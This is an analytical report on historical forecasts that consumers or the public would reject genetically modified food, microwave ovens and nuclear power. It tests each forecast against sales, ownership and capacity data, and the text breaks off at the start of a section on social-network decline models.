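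It seldom traveled that far, because elevators usually mixed GM and conventional corn. Harold Hummel, who managed elevators around Waverly, Nebraska, had one pit for corn at his main site. To keep the two kinds apart, farmers would have needed new bins and had to clean their harvesters between fields. Unless a buyer was willing to pay for this, both kinds went into the same pit. The buyers who did pay were mostly specialists, such as a Japanese brewer who wanted no GM corn in his beer.

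Most of the mixture then went to uses in which consumers never saw the corn or soybeans. Nick Redfield, an analyst at Banc One, told Multinational Monitor that animals eat 50 to 80 percent of some of these crops. Much of the rest becomes syrup, oil or starch. This is a clear case of embedded use, since an American who bought a soda sweetened with GM corn syrup was only choosing a soda. In 1999, Kilman wrote, most Americans did not know that such ingredients were in their groceries. Cotton had even less to do with food, and the Deutsche Bank analysts correctly guessed that it would attract less attention.

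That also explains why the analysts who expected vitamin-enriched crops to rescue the industry correctly predicted its recovery but not the cause. The two traits of 1996 still dominate. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, calculates from AgbioInvestor's data that soybeans, corn, cotton and canola make up about 99 percent of the GM area in the four largest growing countries. The industry never needed to persuade shoppers because they were not the ones choosing the crops.

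In Europe, companies and governments made the choice for shoppers. From 1997 an EU regulation required labels on GM food, and manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2001) point out in *Comportement des consommateurs face aux aliments «avec OGM» et «sans OGM»* that French shops therefore stocked no GM products, so nobody could observe whether the French would buy them. Europe continued to import GM soybeans and maize for livestock, however, and EU law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. In a 1999 survey cited in the same paper, 77 percent of Europeans said they would not buy eggs from hens raised on GM feed, though many have presumably eaten such eggs since.

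### What French shoppers did with their own money

Because shops were not selling GM food, Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux sold it themselves in a laboratory in Grenoble. In July 2000 they made about two thousand calls to random telephone numbers and recruited 97 people who matched the French urban population. The volunteers received 150 francs each and knew only that the research concerned eating habits.

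Participants bid on four kinds of cake or chocolate cookie, all common in French supermarkets. For each one, they wrote down the most they would pay and sealed the bid in an envelope. The experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than that price had to buy at the drawn price, and everyone else bought nothing. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. Someone who values the cookies at 10 francs would overpay by 3 francs if she bid 15 and the draw was 13, and would miss a bargain if she bid 6 and the draw was 8. Participants practiced with a carton of orange juice and then with imaginary goods until their bids came within 5 percent of the best strategy.

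They then bid on the cookies five times, with more information each time. They made their first bids after only tasting the cookies. Next they learned that one product contained GMOs and another did not. Later rounds added the exact thresholds for accidental traces, general facts about GM crops and finally the brand names. A random draw at the end decided which round's bids would count, so any bid might cost real money.

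*Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2004) reports that 35 percent of participants would not buy the GM product, 42 percent would if it was cheap enough, and 23 percent were indifferent or valued it more. The 42 percent cut their bids by an average of 26.5 percent, according to *Consumer behaviours when confronted with GMOs in food* (Ruffieux, 2005). General information about GM crops made no significant difference. In the team's own opinion research, 89 percent of the French opposed GMOs in their food, so well over half of the apparent opponents were willing to buy it at some price.

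With 97 people, the margin of error on the 35 percent is nearly 10 points either way. The participants were also thinking about GMOs much harder than shoppers do in a supermarket. In a companion experiment with chocolate bars, described in Purdue News' *Europeans can't tell modified food by their labels, study finds* (2002), participants had only the ingredient label to look at for three minutes and still did not notice the GM content. The laboratory result probably overstates how many shoppers would refuse a product with a small label, though it may be a fair guide to how many would refuse one with a large label.

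Supermarkets could have had a commercial reason to remove GM food even though 65 percent of shoppers would buy it, some only at a discount. In a hypothetical group of 100 shoppers who would each pay 10 francs for ordinary cookies, 23 would buy a labeled GM version at that price. If the supermarket cut the price to 7.35 francs, and the whole middle group accepted a discount of that size, 65 would buy and it would take in 478 francs, compared with 1,000 from ordinary cookies. GM soy is a minor ingredient and could not make the cookies 26 percent cheaper to produce. Because 35 shoppers would still refuse and the supermarket could not afford the discount, a manager with no strong views on biotechnology would leave the GM version out, and the 65 shoppers who might have bought it would never see it.

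### Labels and gene editing

Congress had a labeling bill before it in November 1999, and Kilman reported that American food industry executives thought a label could set off a European-style backlash. Fiala told Multinational Monitor that labeling was inevitable, and Congress did pass a disclosure law in 2016, with compliance mandatory for food companies from 2022. Farmers did not turn against GM varieties, which still make up more than 90 percent of the main crops.

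The American experience since 2022 is weak evidence, however, of how shoppers would respond to a prominent label on every affected product. The law uses the unfamiliar word "bioengineered" and lets companies put the disclosure behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone. The original rules from the US Department of Agriculture left out refined ingredients in which a laboratory can find no modified genetic material, including much of the corn syrup and soybean oil. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no disclosure either.

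The EU's labeling rule is stricter. Since 2003 it has required a GM label on any food with an ingredient that is more than 0.9 percent GM, even if the GM content is accidental. Below that threshold, only accidental or unavoidable traces are exempt. Debate there has moved to new genomic techniques, the EU's term for gene editing and related methods, which can alter a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the existing GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a regulation that loosens those rules, which still apply until it takes effect.

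The agreed text divides these plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce, are exempt from most of the GM rules. All other plants stay under GM law, as does any plant edited to tolerate a herbicide or make a known insecticide. Most of the world's GM acres are planted with crops that have those traits, so the reform does little for the crops that Ramey was writing about. For plants in the first category, the seed will carry a label but the food will not, so a forecast that European shoppers will refuse gene-edited food would be very hard to score, because most shoppers could not tell which food it was.

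## Microwave ovens and microwave meals

Most Americans who eat GM corn syrup never decided to, but a household has to choose a microwave oven, pay for it and find room for it in the kitchen. Microwave ovens are therefore a more direct test of whether people will refuse a product that frightens them.

### The safety alarm

Raytheon, a weapons manufacturer, sold the first microwave oven in 1947, using technology adapted from wartime radar. Microwaves, a form of radiation, can heat living tissue, but unlike X-rays they lack the energy to knock electrons out of atoms. The alarm was about whether years of low-level exposure had any other effect.

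*The Other Kitchen Debate* (Gamber, 2022) traces concern about leaking microwave ovens to 1968, when leaks were reported at an army medical center. Many of the ovens there had faulty door locks. Congress passed a radiation safety law the same year. In 1969 government scientists tested a random sample of ovens and found that about a third leaked more than the limit they were proposing. That limit took effect in 1971 and still applies. Throughout its life, an oven may leak no more than 5 milliwatts per square centimeter about two inches from its surface.

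In April 1973 the magazine Consumer Reports rated microwave ovens "Not Recommended". Every model it tested leaked some radiation, though each had a sticker certifying that it met the federal standard. The publisher, Consumers Union, objected that nobody knew what level was safe, but did not claim that ovens had hurt anyone. The magazine tested 16 newer models for its June 1976 issue. Consumers Union's *Is Microwave Leakage Hazardous?* reported that none leaked more than 0.5 milliwatts under the government's test conditions, but one leaked more than 20 when testers closed the doors on paper towels.

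Microwave leakage weakens roughly with the square of the distance. If an oven leaked at the American limit of 5 milliwatts, measured 2 inches away, a cook 14 inches away would receive about 0.1 milliwatts, and one four feet away about 0.01. The government considered such levels harmless. Paul Brodeur, a New Yorker writer, pointed out that 0.01 was the Soviet limit for workers, so anyone closer than about four feet to such an oven would receive more than that. His book *The Zapping of America*, published in late 1977, connected kitchen ovens to the microwaves that the Soviet Union had been beaming at the American embassy in Moscow, and accused officials and weapons makers of a cover-up.

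Consumer Reports told its readers what they should do, and Brodeur warned them of a danger, but neither forecast that consumers would reject microwave ovens. Brodeur (1978) even conceded in *Microwave Ovens* that sales had "exceeded the wildest dreams of their makers". He came closest to predicting trouble for the industry when he reported that "some observers" expected so many lawsuits that they would soon overwhelm it, which would have been an institutional block by the courts. People who cite the microwave scare as a failed prediction of consumer rejection are mostly citing warnings.

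### Sales forecasts from the 1970s

The forecasts that gave a date came mainly from the industry and predicted growth. Brodeur quotes an industry projection that a quarter of American homes would have a microwave by 1980. In August 1978 the president of the microwave division at Litton, another big manufacturer, predicted that the market would triple by 1985, mainly because working women had more money to spend.

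| Forecast | What happened | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One home in four by 1980 (industry) | 14 percent in 1980, 21 percent in 1982, 34 percent in 1984 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The market will triple by 1985 (Litton) | Ownership and yearly sales both more than tripled | Right | Right |
| Lawsuits will soon swamp the industry ("some observers") | 61 percent of homes had an oven by 1987 | No verdict | Wrong |

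The Litton forecast did not define "the market", but the verdict is the same whether the term means homes with a microwave oven or annual sales. About 11.5 million homes had one in 1980, so the 1978 figure was presumably lower, and 29 million had one in 1984. Americans bought well over a million ovens in 1977, by Brodeur's count, and manufacturers shipped 12.5 million in 1987. The lawsuit forecast gets no strict verdict because "swamp" could mean a large number of cases or the ruin of the industry. Any lawsuits that followed did not stop people from buying ovens.

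General Electric also forecast that families would buy 675,000 countertop models in the last three months of 1976, a prediction reprinted in Click Americana's *1970s microwave ovens*. Brodeur's total for the whole year was just under a million. Either about two-thirds of the year's purchases came in those three months, or one of the figures is wrong.

The scare seems to have slowed sales for a time. Business Week reported a slump in July 1978 and attributed it partly to Brodeur's book. But microwave ovens had already overtaken gas ranges in yearly sales, and a Consumers Union survey in 1976 suggested that buyers knew about the possible risks and bought anyway.

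### Ownership by year

Histories of the microwave give very different figures for how many homes had one. *Reconsidering the microwave* (2025), an Oxford review, gives 4 percent, 14 percent and nearly 60 percent for the United States in or around 1976, all in one passage. Sales figures rule out the two higher ones. Fourteen percent of the country's roughly 77 million households would be nearly 11 million ovens, when Americans were buying fewer than a million a year. The review pairs its figure of nearly 60 percent with a count of 52 million homes, which fits 1986 or 1987. The Saturday Evening Post (2017) gives 25 percent for 1986, which is too low.

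The original series is the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) household energy survey, which began in 1978. The percentages below come from *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* and EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by owner or renter status, 2024* (2026). The last column is the average number of homes added each year since the row above.

| Year | Share of homes with a microwave | Homes, millions | Homes added per year, millions |
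|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 14 percent | 11.5 | |
| 1984 | 34 percent | 29.2 | 4.4 |
| 1987 | 61 percent | 55.5 | 8.8 |
| 1990 | 79 percent | 74.3 | 6.3 |
| 1993 | 84 percent | 81.5 | 2.4 |
| 1997 | 83 percent | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| 2001 | 86 percent | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 95 percent | 126.3 | 1.5 |

The national figures don't show that some regions adopted microwaves later than others. In 1982 a third of homes in the Plains states had one, compared with 12 percent in New England. A Boston columnist judging by the neighbors' kitchens could reasonably have thought microwaves were a fad, but by 1990, 73 percent of New England homes had one.

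### Why people bought them

Microwave ovens became common even though many owners still worried about their safety. By 1987 more than half of homes had one, yet close to half of the owners in a survey for the Campbell Soup Company that year had safety worries. Ovens had improved, and the government had required warning labels from 1975, but regulators never tightened the leakage limit, which was already in force when Consumer Reports and Brodeur raised the alarm. Jane Brody, the New York Times health columnist, had just bought a microwave when she wrote in 1986 that, ten years earlier, she had responded to her husband's offer of one by asking whether he was trying to get rid of her.

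Price and size changed much more. The first home model, in 1955, cost $1,300 and was about as big as a kitchen range. Amana, a Raytheon brand, released a countertop oven for $495 in 1967. Even in the mid-1970s, an average model cost the equivalent of about $2,000 in 2020 money, according to Gamber, and in a 1980 government survey high-income families were the most likely to own one. By the late 1980s, some small ovens cost less than $100. Growth was fastest from 1984 to 1987, which fits this timing well.

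The industry also credited women's paid work, as Litton did in its forecast, though the evidence for that is weaker. About 45 percent of adult women had jobs in 1973 and the share kept rising, but at least one academic study found that whether a wife worked had little effect on whether the household owned a microwave.

Food companies gave consumers another reason to buy a microwave. Oven manufacturers had advertised it as a replacement for the stove, with pictures of roasts and browned turkeys. But meat came out gray, and only 28 of 410 owners in a 1973 Consumer Reports survey said the oven saved them time. As late as 1990, only 23 percent of households used one for more than half of their cooking. People used it to defrost and reheat food. Makers of frozen food responded by replacing metal trays with paper and plastic ones, and by the late 1980s supermarkets had whole sections of microwave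 food. In March 1973, as Consumers Union was condemning the ovens, a Los Angeles Times food writer had suggested that the time for such sections "may come".

The industry correctly predicted that most homes would buy a microwave, but not how they would use it. The Los Angeles Times' *Micro Raves* noted in 1997 that the microwave still had not become the main cooking appliance, as manufacturers had promised it would.

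### The "slow death" of 2014

The next forecasts of rejection came when nearly everyone had a microwave. Roberto Ferdman's Quartz article *The slow death of the microwave* opens with the claim that America is tired of the appliance. Yearly unit sales had fallen 40 percent from their peak in 2004. John Owen, an analyst at the research firm Mintel, said that microwaves had "sort of had their day". Ferdman attributed the decline to Americans now wanting fresh food, which left more microwaves unused. FoodNavigator-USA's *The slow death of the microwave and the rise of the Crock-Pot* (2014) repeated the story for the food industry a few weeks later.

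Quartz also reported that more than 90 percent of households still had a microwave. By the mid-1990s hardly any households were buying their first microwave, so most sales were replacements. Replacement sales slow when people keep their ovens longer.

Suppose 100 million homes each own one microwave and replace it after ten years. If their purchases are spread evenly, they buy 10 million a year. Now suppose that over the next decade the age at which they replace it creeps up from 10 years to 14. At the start of the decade they are replacing ovens bought ten years before it began. At the end they are replacing ovens that are 14 years old, which they bought four years before it began. In ten years they have worked through only six years' worth of old purchases:

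6 × 10 million = 60 million ovens in ten years, or 6 million a year

Sales are 40 percent lower even though all 100 million homes still have a microwave. Once the replacement age stops rising, sales recover to an average of 100 million ÷ 14, or about 7 million a year. A journalist could easily mistake this for a comeback. The same arithmetic applies to smartphone shipments.

The lifetimes in this example are invented, and a gain of four years in a decade is large, so longer life probably explains only part of the fall. PJ Media (2014) quoted a rebuttal that blamed the housing market, since builders had been fitting microwaves above the stove in new homes until the crash. Second-hand ovens may have mattered too. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Microwaves, more microwaves, and more microwaves* reported a survey in which owners who upgraded gave away 45 percent of their old ovens, sold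 23.5 percent and threw out fewer than 12 percent. Owners can pass on old ovens this way only while friends and relatives still need one.

Ferdman anticipated the saturation argument. He wrote that toaster ovens were about as common as microwaves and lasted about as long, yet their sales had risen 80 percent since 2000. This is his best evidence, but the comparison may not hold. Only about 26 percent of homes used a toaster oven in a typical week in 2024, so many homes may have had none to replace. Rising toaster oven sales also don't show that buyers stopped using their microwaves.

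According to the EIA's survey, about 94 percent of all American homes used a microwave at least once a week in 2024, and just over half of the homes that had one used it eight times a week or more. The Day's *Dishwashers often go unused, survey finds* reports an earlier round in which only 1.4 percent of homes left their microwave unused in a typical week. People may have used microwaves even more in 2000, as Owen and others believed, but they had not stopped using them. New rivals did arrive, and 44 percent of homes now use an air fryer every week, but evidently in addition to a microwave.

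People's fondness for the microwave has varied much more than their ownership of it. Heimlich (2009), in *My Microwave Rules!*, reported that 68 percent of Americans called it a necessity, more than double the share in 1996. A year later, according to The Outline's *I like microwaves*, another Pew survey found people more willing to give up their microwaves than other appliances. From 1997 to 2024, the share of homes with a microwave rose from 83 to 95 percent.

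The "slow death" forecast is wrong on the strict score, because more homes have a microwave than when Ferdman wrote, and almost all of them use it. It could still get credit on a more lenient score if yearly sales kept falling after 2013. The 40 percent drop doesn't count as a correct prediction because it had already happened.

### Frozen meals

Two forecasts about microwave meals are harder to score because neither predicted a specific figure or date. Quartz reported that sales of frozen ready meals had been flat or falling since 2008, after nearly 60 years of growth, and presented this as a lasting change in taste. In 2017 The Spoon, a food technology site, said the heyday of the Hot Pocket, a frozen filled pastry, was "well past us".

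Americans spent a lot more on frozen food in 2020, when the pandemic kept them at home, but this is weak evidence against the claim that they had lost their taste for frozen meals. The total includes pizza, vegetables and ice cream, and it rises with prices even if people buy no more. A fair test would count the ready meals sold per household each year from 2014, so this report reaches no verdict on the claim. A verdict on frozen meals wouldn't settle much about the microwave anyway, because people can heat most of them in an ordinary oven and use the microwave for leftovers.

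The Spoon made its remark in an article marking fifty years of the countertop microwave. The article forecast that the appliance would not last until its hundredth anniversary in 2067. It also predicted that combination ovens, which cook with steam and hot air, would move from restaurants into homes as prices fell below $500.

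## Nuclear power

A household can refuse to buy a microwave oven, but it usually has no say in whether its electricity comes from a reactor. Utilities order reactors, regulators license them, state commissions decide how much of the cost customers will pay, and governments can shut them down. Consumer rejection of nuclear power therefore means public opposition that influences these bodies through license hearings, lawsuits, referendums and elections. This is an institutional block, and the opponents mostly kept using the electricity, much as people who fight a local data center may use a chatbot.

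Voters and officials sometimes blocked nuclear plants directly. California voters closed the Rancho Seco plant in a 1989 referendum. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 review by the federal energy economists Gielecki and Hewlett, attributes the result partly to the plant's poor operating record. On Long Island, state and county officials refused to help plan an evacuation around the Shoreham plant. Its owner finished it and obtained a full-power license in 1989, but closed it without ever running it commercially. But when activists in half a dozen states put measures to halt reactor construction on the ballot in 1976, voters rejected all of them, as the pro-nuclear writer Devanney points out.

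### Forecasts of growth

The largest errors about nuclear power were optimistic. The US Atomic Energy Commission (1972), in *Nuclear power 1973-2000*, forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts (GW) of American capacity by 2000. A large reactor has a capacity of roughly 1 GW. Gielecki and Hewlett counted 99 GW in 1994, when utilities had almost no reactors under construction, so even the low end of the forecast was about eight times that figure.

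The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, was just as hopeful about nuclear power worldwide. In 1974 it predicted about 4,500 GW by 2000, according to edie. By 1980 it had lowered the forecast in its bulletin to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW. It now publishes a low and a high figure every year, and in 2007 it compared several old editions with what countries had built. The 2020 outcome in the table comes from the World Nuclear Association's *Doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 requires 'concerted action', says IAEA* (2021).

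| Edition | Place and year | Projected capacity, GW | Actual capacity, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1972 | United States, 2000 | 825 to 1,500 | About 100 |
| IAEA, 1974 | World, 2000 | About 4,500 | 350 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World, 2000 | 1,030 to 1,650 | 350 |
| IAEA, 1985 | World, 2000 | 502 to 702 | 350 |
| IAEA, 1990 | World, 2005 | 450 to 528 | 368 |
| IAEA, 2000 | World, 2020 | 300 to 520 | 393 |
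| IAEA, 2005 | World, 2020 | 416 to 516 | 393 |

The IAEA describes its ranges as projections, not forecasts. The low figure includes reactors under construction or firmly planned, plus others that the experts think likely, and the high figure is based on countries carrying out nearly all their long-term plans. Readers treat the range as a forecast anyway, and the outcome fell within it for only one of the six IAEA editions in the table. That edition dates from 2000, when the agency was most pessimistic and its low case was a worldwide loss of 50 GW in twenty years. By 2005 its experts were more optimistic, and the range was too high again.

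The 1980s editions extrapolated from a boom in which world capacity nearly doubled between 1980 and 1985. Several American models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated US energy demand in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

*Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expects this growth because of electrification and the power needs of AI data centers. Tripling is the agency's high case. *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026) gives a range of 641 to 1,045 GW for 2050, compared with 377 GW at the end of 2025. The low case for 2050 was 363 GW in the 2020 edition, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA forecasts doubling of nuclear capacity by 2050 in 'high case'*. Its rise of three-quarters in six years reflects governments' attitudes as much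 as anything they have built, and the IAEA's past errors suggest that the result will be near the bottom of the new range or below it.

### Forecasts of decline

Most forecasts that the industry was finished followed one of three accidents: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011.

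The most careful of these forecasts came from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. Its report *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) opens with the judgment that "the present nuclear era is drawing to a close". The office thought nuclear power was unlikely to expand in the United States "in this century" beyond the reactors already under construction, unless technology, management and public acceptance changed significantly. They did not change enough to bring new orders, and by 2000 the IAEA counted no reactors under construction in North America.

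Campaigners forecast a decline in nuclear power worldwide. WISE Paris and Greenpeace (1992), working with the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, counted 421 reactors, ten fewer than at the end of 1988. Flavin wrote up the same survey for Worldwatch in *The nuclear power industry is at a standstill*. He reported that world capacity had just fallen for the first time since the 1950s, and concluded that rising costs and safety fears "spell the end of the nuclear age". *The decline of nuclear power* (1998), by the antinuclear network WISE, called the fall in capacity expected that year the first in history, although Flavin had reported one six years earlier. It described the fall as "a historic turning point" that would lead inevitably to the end of nuclear power in a few decades. In *An Industry Faces Premature Climax* (1999), Flavin and Lenssen predicted that capacity would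 begin a sustained decline by 2002 at the latest. They added that the US Department of Energy expected it to halve within two decades.

Mycle Schneider, a consultant and long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, said in a Worldwatch press release that the Fukushima accident was likely to begin the industry's "final chapter" (Common Dreams, 2011). Morton (2012) wrote in *The dream that failed*, a special report for The Economist, that nuclear power would not go away but that its role "may never be more than marginal".

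| Forecast | Date | Strict score | Lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No US expansion this century beyond reactors under construction (Office of Technology Assessment) | February 1984 | Right | Right |
| The end of the nuclear age (Flavin) | About 1992 | Wrong | Right, on new construction in the West |
| World capacity has passed its turning point (WISE) | October 1998 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sustained fall in world capacity by 2002 (Flavin and Lenssen) | 1999 | Wrong | Wrong |
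| World capacity will halve in two decades (Department of Energy, as Flavin and Lenssen report it) | 1999 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fukushima begins the final chapter (Schneider) | April 2011 | No verdict | Right, in Western Europe |
| The role may never be more than marginal (Morton) | March 2012 | No verdict | Right, on share of electricity |

The Earth Policy Institute's yearly series shows that claims in the 1990s that nuclear capacity had peaked were wrong. World capacity dipped from 328 GW in 1990 to 325 GW in 1991, but it had reached 336 GW by 1993 and 343 GW by 1998, and it then rose every year until 2005. WISE soon conceded the point, reporting in *Nuclear power in 2000* (2000) that capacity had grown again by more than 4 GW. Schneider and Morton have no verdict in the strict column because neither man defined "marginal" or "final" in gigawatts, and a final chapter can last a long time.

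These pessimists did not rely mainly on public rejection. Flavin and Lenssen called nuclear power's biggest problems economic and noted that the last 20 American reactors had cost $3 billion to $4 billion each. They seem to have underestimated how much more electricity owners could get from existing reactors. The average reactor worldwide produced 54 percent of its maximum possible output in 1980 and 81 percent in 2005, according to the IAEA. American owners also began to apply for longer licenses, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Department of Energy's statisticians raised their forecasts in 2002 because of this.

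### Output since 2006

Reactors generated a record 2,660 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2006. Output then fell to about 2,350 TWh in 2012, slowly at first and then sharply after Fukushima, when Japan idled its reactors. It reached a new record of 2,667 TWh in 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Record-breaking year for nuclear electricity generation*, and 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Both are industry sources, but Schneider's own annual report also found a record in 2024, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025).

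A 2012 claim that nuclear output had peaked in 2006 would have looked correct for more than a decade, until output passed the 2006 level. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has not returned to its peak. It has fallen from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent now because total generation has grown much faster than nuclear output.

Recent capacity figures are harder to compare. The IAEA gives 393 GW for 2020 and 377 GW for 2025, while the World Nuclear Association counts 400 GW for 2025. The two 2025 figures probably differ mostly because the IAEA has stopped counting idle reactors, many of them Japanese, as operating. Comparing the IAEA's two figures would therefore exaggerate any decline.

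Lederer reports that more than 60 reactors are under construction. *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (Buckton, 2026) puts 37 of them in China, with a combined capacity of about 42 GW. Nine of the eleven reactors begun in 2025 were Chinese and the other two were Russian. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94 percent of the reactors started over the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

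### Whether protest stopped American reactors

Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* warns AI developers that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed" civilian nuclear power in America. The bankers who compared GM crops with nuclear power in 1999 had a similar history in mind. But the number of working reactors in the country rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, so Reason's claim can only apply to new orders, not to the whole industry.

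American reactor orders collapsed before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people usually blame for the collapse. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. By September 1974 they had deferred 70 and canceled nine, according to a government report quoted by Davis (2019) in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They placed their last order of that era in 1978 and never finished any reactor ordered after 1973.

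Cancellations came later than the fall in orders and were split more evenly between the years before and after the accident. The Wilson Quarterly (1985) counted 40 in the four years before it and 61 afterwards. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 percent of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. At that share, Visualizing Energy's total of more than 120 would mean roughly 50 before and 70 or more after. The think tank Brookings (2016) puts the number after the accident at nearly 100, which is probably too high because it would require a total above 160.

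Slower growth in demand explains much of the early collapse. Suppose a utility must supply 10 GW and a reactor takes ten years to build. If demand grows by 7 percent a year, as American electricity use had for decades, the utility will need 19.7 GW when the reactors open. At 3 percent, it will need 13.4 GW. The number of 1 GW plants it has to build drops from nearly ten to between three and four, even if nobody objects to any of them. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the fall in demand growth since 1974 among five main causes, along with trouble raising money, slow regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems such as shortages of skilled labor.

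Opposition is harder to separate from construction costs and interest rates because the three multiplied one another. A utility borrows to build and earns nothing until the reactor runs. If it spends the same amount each year, compound interest adds the following to the construction bill:

| Interest rate | Six years to build | Twelve years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 16 percent | 41 percent |
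| 12 percent | 35 percent | 101 percent |

Doubling the construction time alone adds 25 percentage points, doubling the interest rate alone adds 19, and doubling both adds 85. The extra 41 points come from the combination, so the added cost can't be divided neatly between the protesters who delayed a plant and the central bankers who raised rates.

Protesters caused only part of the delay. Utilities slowed projects when demand weakened or financing became harder to get, and regulators ordered expensive changes after Three Mile Island. In 1989, the GAO attributed rising costs partly to an outdated licensing process and to unexpected actions by state agencies and public interest groups. This is evidence that opponents made reactors more expensive, though they were one of several causes the GAO named.

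Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* that the accident had a much larger effect, turning the public against nuclear power and halting the growth of an American fleet that had been on course for a goal of 1,000 plants by 2000. But utilities had already deferred 70 reactors by 1974, so the fleet was not on that course. The accident better explains why orders did not revive in the 1980s, though demand was also weak then, and electricity use fell in 1982.

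A later attempt to revive nuclear power met far less protest. The Manhattan Institute's *Is There a Future for Nuclear Power in the United States?* reports that builders in South Carolina abandoned a half-finished project in 2017 because of overruns, and that the cost of two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia roughly doubled to more than $27 billion. Both Vogtle reactors were running by 2024. In 2012 The Economist, quoted in Opinion Dominion's *Nuclear pessimism* (2012), attributed private companies' unwillingness to build partly to local opposition and changeable governments, but mostly to the expense. The American record fits that view. Opposition stopped some plants and raised the cost of others, but slower demand and high costs would probably have ended the boom without it.

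### Four national policies

Germany comes closest to a public rejection, although politicians carried it out. A government that included the Greens agreed around 2000 to phase out reactors. A later one extended their lives in 2010, then reversed the extension within months of the Fukushima accident. The Economist said the shutdown sent the industry a chilling message because the government had until then considered those plants safe. The last three reactors closed in April 2023. Grimston (2012), in *Energy special*, describes similar swings in Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy, where governments that had turned against nuclear power were planning to build again just before Fukushima. In 2010, anyone checking a forecast of rejection in any of these countries would have found nuclear power recovering.

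After the oil shock, the French government decided in 1974 to have its state-owned utility build reactors, without putting the question to voters. Reactors supplied about 75 percent of French electricity by 2000, according to that year's IAEA bulletin. Parliament voted in 2015 to cut the share to half, then dropped the target in 2023. France had protests too, some violent, but opponents had fewer courts and local commissions they could use to delay a plant.

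South Korea planned 16 new reactors in 2000. President Moon Jae-in took office in 2017 promising to phase out nuclear power, and asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two reactors that were under construction. This was a rare case in which ordinary people made the decision. About 60 percent voted to finish the reactors, while a smaller majority wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Moon's successor abandoned the phase-out in 2022.

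China suspended new reactor approvals after Fukushima and then resumed them, and by September 2026 it had 64 working reactors. One that it connected in 2025 took 62 months to build, while an Indian reactor that opened the same year took 163. Street protests in Jiangmen led local officials to cancel a uranium-processing plant in 2013, but central planners decide how many reactors to build, and their orders have not depended on polls.

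### Opinion and construction

Americans favored nuclear power by about two to one until 1978, according to Devanney. The Wilson Quarterly reports that opinion was 53 to 29 percent in favor just before the Three Mile Island accident, with a majority against afterwards. Utilities had begun to defer and cancel reactors about five years before opinion turned, so the shift cannot have prompted those first decisions. Gielecki and Hewlett noted in 1994 that the public sometimes saw a future for nuclear power in the abstract, but that few people would accept a new plant near them.

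Public support for nuclear power has since recovered, fallen and recovered again. Gallup, which asks whether Americans favor nuclear energy as one way of providing electricity, found 62 percent in favor in 2010, 44 percent in 2016 and 61 percent in 2025. The 2010 peak coincided with a rush of plans for new reactors. Grimston counted 28 preliminary license applications in the United States before Fukushima, and utilities finished two of those reactors, at Vogtle. The 2025 peak has come before any comparable wave of construction. Technology companies now want electricity for their data centers, and several owners are preparing to reopen reactors they had closed as unprofitable.

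## Social media

A forecast that people will leave a social network is plainly about consumers, because anyone can close an account in a few minutes, whereas a household can't refuse a nuclear reactor. Such forecasts are still hard to make. People join partly because their friends do, and may leave for the same reason, so departures can be slow for years and then come all at once.

*Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (Cannarella and Spechler, 2014) forecast that Facebook would shrink to a fifth of its peak size within about a year. The paper, by two Princeton graduate students, used a method from the study of epidemics.

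### Joining and leaving as infections

The standard epidemic model sorts a population of N people into three groups. S is the number who could still catch the disease, I the number who have it, and R the number who have recovered and are immune. Cannarella and Spechler let S stand for people who might join a network, I for its current users, and R for people who have left for good or refuse to join. Potential users join through contact with current ones:

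joining per week = β × I × S ÷ N

The constant β sets how readily contact leads to joining. In an ordinary epidemic, patients recover at a steady rate whoever they meet. Cannarella and Spechler doubted that people leave a network this way, since nobody signs up for a fixed period. They assumed that users lose interest when their friends do, which makes leaving contagious too:

leaving per week = ν × I × R ÷ N

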